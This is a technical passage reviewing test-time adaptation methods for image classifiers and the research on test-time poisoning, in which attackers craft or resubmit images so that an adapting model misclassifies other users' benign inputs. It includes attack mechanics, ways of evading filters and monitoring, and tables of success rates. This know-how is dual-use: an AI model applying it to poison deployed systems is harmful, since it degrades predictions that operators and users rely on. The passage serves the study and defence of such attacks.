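The simplest remedy is to learn from fewer images. EATA multiplies each image's entropy H by a weight:

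w = exp(H₀ − H) if H < H₀ and |cos(y, ȳ)| < ε, and otherwise w = 0

Here y is the list of predicted probabilities for the image, and ȳ is the average of the earlier predictions. With 1,000 classes, the usual threshold H₀ is 0.4 × ln 1000, or 2.76. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with 3 gets 0. The cosine measures how similar the prediction is to the average, so the second condition excludes images that would only reinforce what the model already predicts often.

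This filter removes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. With three classes, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.44. A misclassified no-entry sign with predicted probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.39, so it would pass.

EATA's second component limits how far the parameters can move. It adds a penalty

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, and ωᵢ estimates how important that parameter was to the source model. If the entropy loss pushes on one parameter with a constant force g, the two balance at a distance of g/(2λωᵢ) from the source value. Important parameters therefore move least. Estimating ωᵢ takes about 2,000 images like those in the training set, which an operator who only downloaded the model may not have.

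In the CCC results, accuracy was 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it. The penalty also slowed adaptation, which lowered accuracy by 2 points on the shorter test. With a vision transformer, EATA did worse than the source model despite the penalty, reaching 38.5% on CCC at medium difficulty compared with 42.0%. Press and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't help.

SAR combines the same entropy threshold with the search for flat regions described earlier. It also keeps a running average of the entropy and resets the model to its source parameters when that average falls low enough to suggest collapse, since a collapsed model gives every input a confident prediction.

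Niu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on the class-sorted stream. The vision transformer's accuracy was 47.6% with plain entropy minimisation, 53.1% with the filter, 54.5% when flat regions were added and 58.2% when the reset was added too. Nearly all of the reset's gain came from snow and frost, where accuracy rose from about 20% to nearly 50%. The group-normalised ResNet-50 gained nothing from the reset. Limiting the size of every gradient, a simpler idea, worked poorly because a tight limit left almost no benefit from adapting and a loose one didn't prevent collapse.

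### Averaged weights and balanced memories

CoTTA tries to supply better labels. Like RPL, it trains a student on a teacher's predictions, but its teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← 0.999 · θ_teacher + 0.001 · θ_student

In CoTTA, one bad student update barely changes the teacher. The method also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step, so after 1,000 steps it has restored about 63% of them at least once.

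*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) explains why averaging only delays the damage. The source model's share of the teacher after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and under 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next one.

The proposed remedy is never to update the teacher. The student still learns, because the two networks see differently altered versions of each image, but its errors can't reach the teacher. On CCC, this raised CoTTA's accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3%, slightly below the 27.3% that test-batch normalisation reached without learning anything. But on ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, because the student's useful updates can't reach the teacher either.

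NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) are designed for streams where one class appears for a long stretch. Both keep a small memory of recent images, balanced by predicted class, and update the model from this memory instead of the latest batch. Suppose the memory holds 20 images from each of the three sign classes when a long run of stop signs begins. Each new stop sign replaces an older stop sign and the other 40 images stay, so the statistics and gradients still reflect all three classes.

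The memory balances classes by the model's predicted labels, so misclassified images take places meant for images that belong to the class. It also has to be large enough for the number of classes, which may partly explain RoTTA's uneven results in the tests by Sójka and colleagues. They repeated each dataset 20 times. RoTTA reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 79.1% for test-batch normalisation, but only 13.2% on ImageNet-C, below the source model's 18.0%.

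### Resetting on a schedule

RDumb uses EATA's weighted entropy loss without the penalty and restores the source model every 1,000 steps. With batches of 64, that is every 64,000 images, or about 36 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. RDumb beat every other method in the CCC table above. It also reached 50.2% with the vision transformer on which EATA had failed.

Periodic resets, though crude, work because the model adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues used for tuning, EATA without its penalty reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps. A reset therefore causes a short period of poor predictions but prevents a much longer one. Accuracy on the tuning data varied little with the reset interval, at 46.0% for 500 steps, 46.7% for 1,000 and 46.4% for 2,000.

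Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that a fixed schedule resets the model whether or not it is close to collapse, and that a full reset erases knowledge that might be useful later. Their method determines when to reset and which parts of the network to restore, and they report improvements on long streams, particularly on difficult ones.

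RDumb is still hard to beat. Over five long benchmarks with batches of 64, Sójka and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 53.3% for RDumb, 50.5% for EATA, 49.6% for SAR, 46.4% for test-batch normalisation and 17.4% for TENT, compared with 36.4% for the source model. With batches of ten, RDumb fell to 46.2%, behind EATA at 47.6% and a contrastive method with a fixed teacher at 48.8%.

### Settings chosen with test labels

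All these methods have hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, that the operator must choose before adaptation starts. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), a benchmark of ten methods, found that these choices can determine the result and are hard to get right even with the test labels. The benchmark's scores use settings chosen with those labels, which an operator would not have, so they may be much better than what an operator would get.

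Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. They ran each method with a range of settings and then picked one setting by various rules, most of which needed no test labels. The table gives the resulting accuracy with batches of ten.

| Rule for choosing settings | TENT, CIFAR-100-C | TENT, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C |
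|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| All test labels | 60.2% | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Labels for 100 test images | 59.2% | 30.3% | 32.3% |
| Labels from another benchmark | 59.6% | 31.1% | 14.6% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy selects a collapsed model, for the same reason minimising entropy can produce one. The ranking of the methods also depends on how their settings are chosen. EATA beats TENT by 4.6 points when the settings are chosen using the test labels, but loses by 16.5 points when they come from CIFAR-100-C. EATA has more settings to choose, so its performance depends more on access to the labels.

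Settings that work well on a short stream can also fail on a longer one. On the ordinary CIFAR-100-C stream, TENT lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when its settings came from another benchmark instead of being chosen using test labels. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, TENT reached 60.4% accuracy with settings chosen using test labels, but only 28.7% with settings from the other benchmark.

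MEMO, which adapts to altered copies of one image and then resets, was the least sensitive method. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed between 22.6% and 25.0% under every rule tested. But Niu and colleagues needed 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images with MEMO, compared with 110 seconds for TENT. Such delays also affect accuracy when images keep arriving. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) found that methods generally did worse when the test counted their computing time.

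Rusak and colleagues recommend choosing settings on the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions and keeping them for other datasets. This avoids using test labels, but EATA's 14.6% shows that settings don't always transfer. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers outlining organs and lesions in medical scans, also found that results were highly sensitive to the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of layers. Entropy and consistency were unreliable guides because they varied between hospitals.

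In the study by Cygert and colleagues, using labels for 100 random test images to choose settings brought most methods within a point of their results with the best available settings. Labelling 100 images is little work for a hospital with one new scanner, but a carmaker would have to obtain the labels before fog arrived, and might need new ones for snow.

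## Why adaptation creates an attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can influence its behaviour. Anybody who can send an image to a frozen classifier can influence only the prediction for that image. If the classifier adapts, the same image may also affect predictions for other people's images.

### Evasion, training-data poisoning and test-time poisoning

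In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input that the model gets wrong. For example, an attacker could put stickers on a stop sign so that the classifier reads it as a speed-limit sign. This doesn't change how it classifies other signs. In training-data poisoning, the attacker slips harmful examples into the training set, and the model then misclassifies images that nobody has altered.

In test-time poisoning, the attacker submits crafted inputs to a deployed model so that, after adapting to them, it misclassifies benign inputs. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that the obvious precautions against the other two attacks don't prevent this one. Even if its training data was clean, a model that has adapted to an attacker's images can misclassify an unaltered photograph.

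Test-time poisoning is harder than training-data poisoning in some ways. Cong and colleagues note that training reuses poisoned examples in every pass over the data, whereas a test image usually contributes to only one update. That update often changes only a few parameters, and benign images in the same stream may counteract it. Attackers also can't refine an image by sending many variants and comparing the results, as they could with a frozen model, because the model changes with each query. But they don't need access to the training set; they only need to be able to submit images.

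### The argument in four premises

1. The prediction for one input depends on other inputs.
2. Outsiders can supply some of those other inputs.
3. No label checks the update that they cause.
4. The change reaches benign inputs before a reset removes it or later inputs dilute it.

If all four premises hold, an outsider can alter predictions for benign inputs. The premises don't establish how large the effect is, and an operator can block the attack by making any one of them false.

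### Two channels

One input can affect another through the normalisation statistics or through the learned parameters. With test-batch normalisation, an image immediately affects the others in its batch, because they are all normalised with the same means and variances. A change to the learned parameters affects later batches. The table shows which of these routes exist in the usual forms of the four methods.

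| Method | Normalisation statistics | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TTT | Closed | Closed, because of the reset |
| Online TTT | Closed | Open, through the feature extractor |
| DUA | Open across images, through the stored statistics | Closed |
| TENT | Open within each batch | Open, through γ and β |
| RPL | Usually open within each batch | Open, through γ and β |

The TTT networks here use group normalisation, so one image cannot affect another's prediction through normalisation statistics. DUA never mixes different users' images in a batch, but each image changes the stored statistics used for the next. Cong and colleagues exploit this by adding random noise to ordinary images, without needing gradients or a copy of the model.

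An attacker also has much more influence on DUA just after the system starts, because DUA's step shrinks over time. With the standard settings, the first ten images receive about 55% of the weight in the statistics immediately after they are processed. Once the step has settled at 0.005, the latest ten images receive only about 5%.

The attack by Wu and colleagues mainly uses the statistics channel. When they also simulated the gradient step on the parameters, the success rate usually changed by less than one percentage point, while the computation took about ten times as long. Ignoring that step also meant the attacker didn't need to know which adaptation method the victim used. But Su and colleagues argue that an attack built this way gives little evidence about lasting damage, because malicious images tailored to one batch may disrupt its predictions without corrupting what the model learns.

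### Ten malicious activations in a batch of 200

Suppose one channel of a normalisation layer produces a single value, or activation, for each of 200 images. The 190 benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker's ten images all produce a 10. The batch mean is then

(190 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 200 = 0.5

and the variance is the mean square minus the squared mean:

(190 × 1 + 10 × 100) / 200 − 0.5² = 5.70

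The standard deviation is therefore 2.39. A benign activation of 1.0, which would have stayed at about 1.0 without the attack, becomes (1.0 − 0.5)/2.39 = 0.21. The benign image is unchanged, but the next layer receives about a fifth of the signal. More extreme values have a larger effect.

| Malicious activations | Mean | Standard deviation | Benign 1.0 becomes | Benign −1.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
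| None | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.39 | 0.21 | −0.63 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.47 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 5 | 21.8 | −0.18 | −0.28 |

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that even one malicious value can move a mean without limit, and proposes using the median instead. The effect on the layer's output has a limit, because the standard deviation grows too. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, every benign normalised activation approaches −0.23 as the malicious activations grow, so the channel gives almost the same output for all benign images.

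Smaller changes follow a simple formula. If ẑ is the standardised benign activation and x̂ᵢ the standardised activation of malicious image i, then raising the malicious activation xᵢ changes ẑ at the rate

∂ẑ/∂xᵢ = −(1 + ẑ · x̂ᵢ) / (nσ)

where n is the batch size and σ the standard deviation. (Wu and colleagues derive the same expression with a minus sign inside the bracket, which appears to be a slip.) In a batch of 200 with σ = 1, raising a malicious activation slightly from the mean lowers a benign activation of 1.0 by only 0.005 per unit. The effect grows as the malicious activation becomes more extreme, and several malicious images can push in the same direction.

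The example gives the attacker more control than a real attacker would have. A real attacker chooses pixels, which have a fixed range, and may be unable to produce an activation of 10. A channel also has a value at every location in its map. If the ten malicious images reached 10 at only a tenth of their locations and had benign values elsewhere, the activation of 1.0 would fall only to 0.78. Keeping the alterations too small for a person to notice restricts the attacker further.

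It also leaves out what happens across layers. The layer standardises the malicious activations too, so a 10 becomes 3.98 before it reaches the next layer. Park and colleagues found that in real networks, malicious images looked much like benign ones in the early layers and became outliers only in deeper ones. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which small alterations barely change. A real attack therefore probably works through many small shifts that build up from layer to layer.

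Even a large shift in one channel may not change the predicted class, because the prediction depends on many channels. Wu and colleagues therefore run gradient descent on the pixels of the malicious images, using the loss for the benign image they want the model to misclassify. This finds shifts in many channels that together favour the wrong class.

### Two ambiguous images and a learned parameter

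The earlier two-class sign classifier, in which TENT adjusts only a shift β and a positive score means "stop", illustrates the learned-parameter channel. Suppose each batch has three stop signs scoring 3, 2 and 2, and three give-way signs each scoring −2. With these signs alone, β settles near −0.2 and every prediction is correct. An attacker then adds two ambiguous images to each batch. Each scores 0.5, so the unadapted classifier labels it "stop" with 62% confidence.

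| β | Push from the six benign signs | Push from the two malicious images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | +0.24 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| 2 | +0.17 | +0.35 |

At first the benign signs move β down, but the malicious images move it up by more, and their effect grows as the rising β makes them look more like stop signs. Once β passes about 1.7, the benign signs move it up too, so the classifier will collapse even if the attacker stops there. All six benign signs are still classified correctly at that point, because the give-way signs do not score positive until β reaches 2.

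### Methods that treat each image separately

The first premise doesn't hold for methods that make independent predictions, such as standard TTT. With these methods, an attacker's image can't affect the predictions for anyone else's images, although the methods remain open to evasion.

Predictions are independent only if the model processes each input separately and resets before the next one. DUA in its usual form doesn't reset, and TENT with a reset after every batch still processes the inputs in a batch together. Wu and colleagues list DUA among the methods that avoid the risk by making independent predictions, but this is wrong for its usual form.

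### Private models and limited knowledge

In the simplest form of the second premise, a stranger uploads images to a shared service. This form fails if each user has a private model and separate batches.

Private adaptation reduces the number of people who can supply inputs, but not always to one, because the owner of a device doesn't control every input it receives. A car's camera photographs posters that other people put up, and a user may submit pictures downloaded from a website. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, define attacker and victim by the role of each input, so both can use the same account or device. Their attack is meant to make the adapted model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger, which could be a physical patch on an object. The attacker must still get the poisoned images into the same batch, which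 would be harder through a camera than by uploading files. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) considers poisoning in federated systems, where many devices share in training a model and each client then personalises it at test time.

Su and colleagues also object that an attacker on an ordinary cloud service cannot see other users' images or the model's current weights, so experiments that grant this access may exaggerate the danger. Researchers have made quite different assumptions about the attacker.

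| Study | What the attacker knows about the model | Can the attacker see benign inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights before each batch | Yes |
| Cong and colleagues | Adaptation method, and data similar to the training set | No |
| Su and colleagues | Architecture, initial weights, and outputs for the attacker's own queries | No |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Architecture and initial weights | No |

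The criticism affects how well an attacker can design harmful inputs, but outsiders can still supply inputs. Su and colleagues themselves train a local model to imitate the deployed model's answers to the attacker's queries. They then craft poisoned images whose internal features resemble those of ordinary images. They reason that, because of this similarity, an update that makes the model worse on the poisoned images should also make it worse on ordinary ones.

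### Filters without labels

Even without labels, a system can exclude suspicious images from its updates, and entropy filters such as EATA's stop some attacks this way. Suppose a poisoned stop sign gets probabilities of 0% for "stop" and 50% for each of the other two classes. Its entropy is 0.69, above the three-class threshold of 0.44, so the filter excludes it. But an attacker who knows about the filter can aim for a confident mistake instead, which would pass just as the misclassified no-entry sign did.

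Park and colleagues tested two filters, one based on entropy and one on confidence, on batches in which 20% of the images were malicious. At least 15% of the images that passed were still malicious. These images also tended to produce small gradients, so looking for unusually large updates wouldn't have found them. A filter also only controls which images contribute to the gradient. If the excluded images stay in the batch while the network computes its means and variances, they can still affect its predictions through those statistics.

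A filter that rejects every image unlike the training data conflicts with the purpose of adaptation, because it would also reject the foggy images the classifier is meant to adapt to. Wu and colleagues exploit this by shaping artificial snow and fog so that malicious images resemble the benign ones around them.

The attacker may not need to alter any images. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) proposes an attack that needs only labelled images and the model's answers. The attacker submits images of one class, keeps those the model gets wrong, and resubmits them in later batches. The model trains on its wrong answers and on randomly altered copies of those images, which gradually moves the boundary between classes. More images of the target class then fall on the wrong side, and the attacker can reuse those too.

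In a simulation with two overlapping groups of points, the model collapsed when it trained on both the repeated mistakes and the altered copies. Without the copies, its decision boundary moved but the model did not collapse completely. Hoang and colleagues note that ordinary users could cause the same problem by accident, for example by resubmitting a photograph that the classifier keeps getting wrong.

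Operators can also monitor the model's predictions for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in one class. Nguyen and Nguyen design their attack to avoid detection by penalising changes to the predictions for images without the trigger. This makes the attack harder to optimise, because the gradients for attacking and for staying hidden conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. Monitoring therefore constrains the attacker, but normal-looking predictions don't prove that the update was harmless.

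### Recovery through later benign inputs

Benign images can undo some of the damage. Cong and colleagues poisoned a DUA model with 50 or 500 images, then gave it 500 benign images with glass blur. Its accuracy on other blurred images recovered to about 66% in both cases. This is consistent with the update rule, because 500 images at DUA's smallest step leave only about 8% of the weight on everything before them.

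However, recovery takes time, and the model is still damaged when it classifies the benign images that help repair it. After 20 poisoned images, 100 benign ones brought accuracy back only to 64.5%. Accuracy also depends on the order of the images. With 500 of each kind, it was 66.2% when the benign images came last and 44.4% when the poisoned images came last.

Recovery also depends on the attacker stopping. If a tenth of the images DUA receives are still poisoned, the stored mean settles, on average, a tenth of the way from the benign mean to the poisoned one, however many benign images arrive. Later benign images cannot undo an attack on TENT's batch statistics, because TENT has already returned the wrong predictions.

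Whether learned parameters recover after an attack depends on how far they have moved. Cong and colleagues regard recovery from their attacks as inevitable, whereas Hoang and colleagues say that only restoring the source parameters can repair a collapsed model. The toy classifier is consistent with both views. If the attacker stops before β reaches about 1.7, benign signs bring it back towards −0.2, but after that they make the problem worse. A scheduled reset would limit how long the damage lasts, although an attacker could start again after each one.

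## What poisoning experiments have measured

Poisoning experiments report a success rate or an error rate, depending on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give one chosen benign image a particular wrong label, and the success rate is the share of attempts in which it does. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to do badly on all benign images, so experiments compare its error rate on those images with and without the attack.

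### Ten malicious images in a batch of 200

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested an attacker with nearly every advantage, including knowledge of the model's current weights and the benign images. In the main experiments, the attacker could set the pixels of the malicious images to any valid values.

Each attempt used one batch of 200 images with medium-severity corruption. The researchers picked one benign image and one wrong label at random, and counted the attempt as a success if the adapted model gave the image that label. The first column of results is for test-batch normalisation alone.

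| Benchmark and network | Malicious images | New statistics only | TENT | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 49.5% |
| | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-26 | 10 | 46.8% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% | 82.9% |
| | 40 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 66.4% |
| | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 96.0% |
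| | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 98.67% of attempts against TENT (370 of 375) and 96.00% against RPL (360 of 375). On CIFAR-10-C, attacks with ten malicious images out of 200 succeeded less than a quarter of the time, which is still far above chance. Without an attack, TENT misclassified about 10.5% of the CIFAR-10-C images, so a given wrong label would come up about 1% of the time if the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

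Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch-normalisation layers are easier to attack, provided there are enough malicious images. Their comparison gives this only weak support. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack on TENT succeeded 65.3% of the time on a network with 16 of these layers, 89.6% with 25 and 83.9% with 28. Image size probably matters too, because an attacker can adjust 49 times as many values in a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture as in a CIFAR picture. The number of classes also appears to matter. The two CIFAR benchmarks have the same image size and used the same type of network, but 20 malicious images were much more effective on the one with 100 classes.

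Controlling one prediction was much easier than raising the error across a whole batch, which is the aim of the indiscriminate attack. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images raised TENT's error by 16.8 points, to 62.4%, and RPL's by 14.0 points, to 57.1%. Twenty raised them to 75.0% and 67.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images raised TENT's error from 10.5% to 27.0%.

An attacker can also try to hide the damage. Wu and colleagues did this by adding a term to the attack's objective that rewarded correct predictions on the other benign images. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C and test-batch normalisation, the attack's success rate stayed above 75%, while accuracy on the other benign images fell by only about 2 points.

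The attack needed more malicious images when the changes to them had to be hard to see. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly limit how far an attacker may change each one. With a limit of 32, five malicious images on ImageNet-C did about as well as unrestricted ones. With a limit of 8, where the change is almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 images for a success rate near 100%. Wu and colleagues also disguised 20 malicious images as snowy or foggy photographs, and this attack succeeded against TENT 68% of the time with snow and 76% with fog. However, the 375 attempts were spread over 15 corruptions, with only 25 for each, so these rates represent 17 and 19 successes.

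### An attacker who never sees the target

Cong and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows the adaptation method but sees neither the target's weights nor its outputs. For TTT, TENT and RPL, the attacker trains a substitute model and alters images to raise the adaptation loss on that model, expecting the target to react similarly. The substitute for TENT and RPL had a different architecture from the targets. For DUA, random noise was enough, so the attacker needed no substitute model.

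The best-known result from this study is that ten poisoned images reduced a DUA model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The paper's introduction wrongly attributes this drop to a TTT model. The figures come from a plot of DUA models in the results section, and 76.20% is the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, whereas the version prepared for TTT starts at 65.20%.

This result is due more to the heavy weight DUA gives its first few images than to the attacker's skill. A user with a faulty camera might do similar damage by accident. The test images were uncorrupted, so the source statistics were already good and adaptation could improve little.

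Deliberately crafted images reduced TTT's accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10 images with severe glass blur, the frozen ResNet-18 was 61.9% accurate. Online TTT's accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 poisoned images and 27.0% after 100. The poisoned images had a rotation loss of around 1.5, slightly worse than the 1.39 of a uniform guess, while benign images had losses near zero. The extractor therefore had a large error to correct on each poisoned image, and correcting it damaged the features that the main head used.

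These TTT networks used group normalisation, so all of this damage came through the learned weights. Replacing batch normalisation would therefore stop one user's images from skewing the statistics applied to another's, but would not protect a model that keeps its gradient updates. Wu and colleagues point out that attacking a network without batch normalisation takes more computation, because the attacker can no longer ignore the gradient step when crafting the images.

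TENT and RPL were harder to damage. The table shows how much accuracy a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost after 40 batches containing only poisoned images.

| Test images | TENT | RPL |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.5 points | 7.7 points |
| Contrast | 15.2 points | 10.1 points |

The attack on TENT took 8,000 poisoned images, compared with 100 for TTT. Cong and colleagues attribute the difference to TTT updating more parameters. That is plausible, but TTT also takes an update step for every image, while TENT takes one for every 200. The poisoned images therefore caused 100 steps in TTT and 40 in TENT, so the two attacks differ much less in steps than in images.

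RPL was slightly less accurate than TENT on a benign stream, but under attack it lost about 5 points less on both, so it ended up more accurate.

For TENT and RPL, Cong and colleagues let the model adapt to the benign test images before measuring its accuracy on them. The statistics came from benign images, so they measured only the damage that remained in γ and β. Wu and colleagues measured mainly the immediate effect of malicious images on statistics shared within a batch. The 98.67% that Wu and colleagues reported for TENT and the 12.5-point loss that Cong and colleagues reported measure different effects, so neither result is a reason to doubt the other.

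An attacker would rarely control the whole stream, so Cong and colleagues also mixed poisoned and benign images at random. When each image had a 20% chance of being poisoned, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on original images, 4.9 on fog, 6.6 on glass blur and 11.6 on contrast.

Benign images seen before the attack gave only partial protection. Adapting to 5,000 benign blurred images raised TTT's accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. Without the benign images, 100 poisoned images lowered it by 36.9 points. Benign images that arrived after the attack helped more, and TTT, TENT and RPL recovered in broadly the same way as DUA.

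### Stricter rules and a stronger attack

Su and colleagues object to assuming that an attacker can see the current weights and other users' images. They also argue that a real attacker is unlikely to be able to send all the poison before adaptation begins, and that every query should count towards the attacker's budget because repeated queries could raise an alarm. The timing objection applies to Cong and colleagues' main results, but not to their mixed streams.

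Su and colleagues then reran the earlier attacks under their own rules and added two new ones. Both new attacks keep the internal features of the poisoned images close to those of ordinary images. The first, listed in the table as "confident mistakes", makes the model confidently wrong about each poisoned image while spreading the wrong labels evenly over the classes. The second, listed as "spread-out mistakes", aims for zero probability on the correct class and equal probabilities on all the others.

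The figures are error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity, with the 15 corruptions in sequence and poison making up half of the stream. The frozen source model's error was 43.8%. ROID (2024) repeatedly blends the adapted weights with those of the source model.

| Attack | TENT | RPL | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
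| Wu and colleagues, modified | 26.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Cong and colleagues, modified | 33.8% | 22.4% | 23.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| Confident mistakes | 54.1% | 52.0% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Spread-out mistakes | 73.9% | 72.4% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 17.0% |

As Su and colleagues argue, the earlier attacks had little effect on CoTTA and ROID. Even under the new attacks, both methods had error rates below 20%, less than half that of the frozen model. An operator who expected one of these attacks would still do better to adapt with CoTTA than not to adapt.

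The same experiment gave the opposite result for TENT. The spread-out attack raised its error from 19.72% to 73.86%, much higher than the earlier attacks did under the same rules. RPL did almost as badly, so its robustness to Cong and colleagues' attack did not extend to a stronger one. EATA ignores high-entropy images and, as expected, did better against spread-out mistakes than confident ones.

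CoTTA and ROID, whose error barely changed under attack on CIFAR-10-C, also look less secure on ImageNet-C. The most damaging attack there was an older one that pushes the model's prediction for each poisoned image away from the correct label. When the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period, this attack raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4% and ROID's from 50.4% to 59.8%.

The rules were also looser in some respects. Half of the stream is a large share for one attacker to supply. The attacker could also change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 77 out of 255, compared with the limit of 32 in Cong and colleagues' experiments. Su and colleagues point out that heavy corruption makes such changes harder to notice, but they would be conspicuous on a clear photograph.

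### Which assumption changes which number

It is fair to object that assuming full access is unrealistic, but dropping the assumption hardly reduces the damage to TENT. Su and colleagues ran the spread-out attack on TENT without matching the features. The error was 63.0% when the attacker used only the initial weights, 72.8% when the attacker kept a local copy up to date by imitating the model's answers, and 72.0% with the actual current weights. Full access made more difference for EATA, where confident mistakes (with matched features) caused an error of 45.2% with the imitated copy and 52.3% with the actual weights.

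The attacker's share of the stream mattered far more. The figures below use the more damaging of the two new attacks for each method.

| Share of poisoned images | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.2% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 62.2% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 45.2% | 26.8% |

In Su and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 10% of the data nearly doubled TENT's error, but raised EATA's by about 4 points and SAR's by only 1. Their conclusion that the attacks work whatever the budget therefore holds for TENT, but less clearly for EATA and SAR.

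The reason Wu and colleagues' attack weakened so much is less clear, because Su and colleagues changed several things at once. The attacker no longer saw the current weights or the benign images. Su and colleagues also describe placing the poison between benign batches, although their formal definition allows poisoned and benign images in the same batch. Losing access to the weights can't be the main reason, because adding the updated local copy and the matched features raised TENT's error only from 26.0% to 27.0%.

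Separate batches are a more likely explanation, since malicious images can't distort the statistics of a batch that doesn't contain them. So the 98.67% success rate is still relevant to a service that pools images from different users. Su and colleagues' results are a better guide to lasting damage to a service that keeps users' batches separate but adapts one shared model.

### High entropy alone does not explain the damage

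Su and colleagues attribute the strength of the spread-out attack to the large gradients that high-entropy images produce. For TENT, this can't be the whole reason, because the entropy gradient, −pₖ(log pₖ + H), is zero when the probabilities are all equal, which is when entropy is highest.

The entropy gradient is also zero at the exact target of the spread-out attack, so TENT would learn nothing from an image that reached it. With ten classes, the correct one has p = 0 there and the other nine have p = 1/9. The entropy is then ln 9, which cancels log(1/9) for each of the nine, and the term for the correct class is zero because p = 0.

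In practice the attacker will miss slightly, and the direction of the miss matters. Suppose two poisoned photographs of a stop sign produce the following predictions in the three-class sign classifier.

| | Stop | Give way | Speed limit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image, probability | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.097 |
| First image, gradient | −0.027 | +0.004 | +0.023 | |
| Second image, probability | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.752 |
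| Second image, gradient | +0.063 | −0.145 | +0.082 | |

TENT moves each logit against its gradient. With the nearly uniform prediction, it makes a small change, and in the right direction, since "stop" goes up. With the prediction that rules out "stop", it makes a change about five times as large and raises "give way". The image with the lower entropy does more harm. (The effect on γ and β also depends on how strongly they influence the logits, so a small gradient here does not always mean a small update.)

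The experiments fit this account. Maximising the entropy, as in Cong and colleagues' attack, gave TENT an error of 33.8%, while spreading the probability over the wrong classes gave 63.0%. Both attacks used only the initial weights and no matched features. Making the model lean towards a wrong answer seems to matter most, because TENT then reinforces that answer.

RPL's gradient doesn't vanish in the same way. If ten classes are equally likely, the gradient on the logit of the class chosen as the label has a size of 0.1^0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.14. This is larger than the 0.09 for a label with a probability of 0.9. Yet maximising the entropy raised RPL's error by little more than a percentage point. A large update does limited harm if the pseudo-label is often still correct.

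### Resubmitted mistakes and triggers

An attacker can poison the model without altering any images, but has to keep submitting them for longer. Hoang and colleagues (2024) did this by resubmitting images that the model had misclassified, sending 500 batches of 64 images. They repeated the attack ten times with different victim classes and measured the error averaged over all classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
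|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 53.5% |

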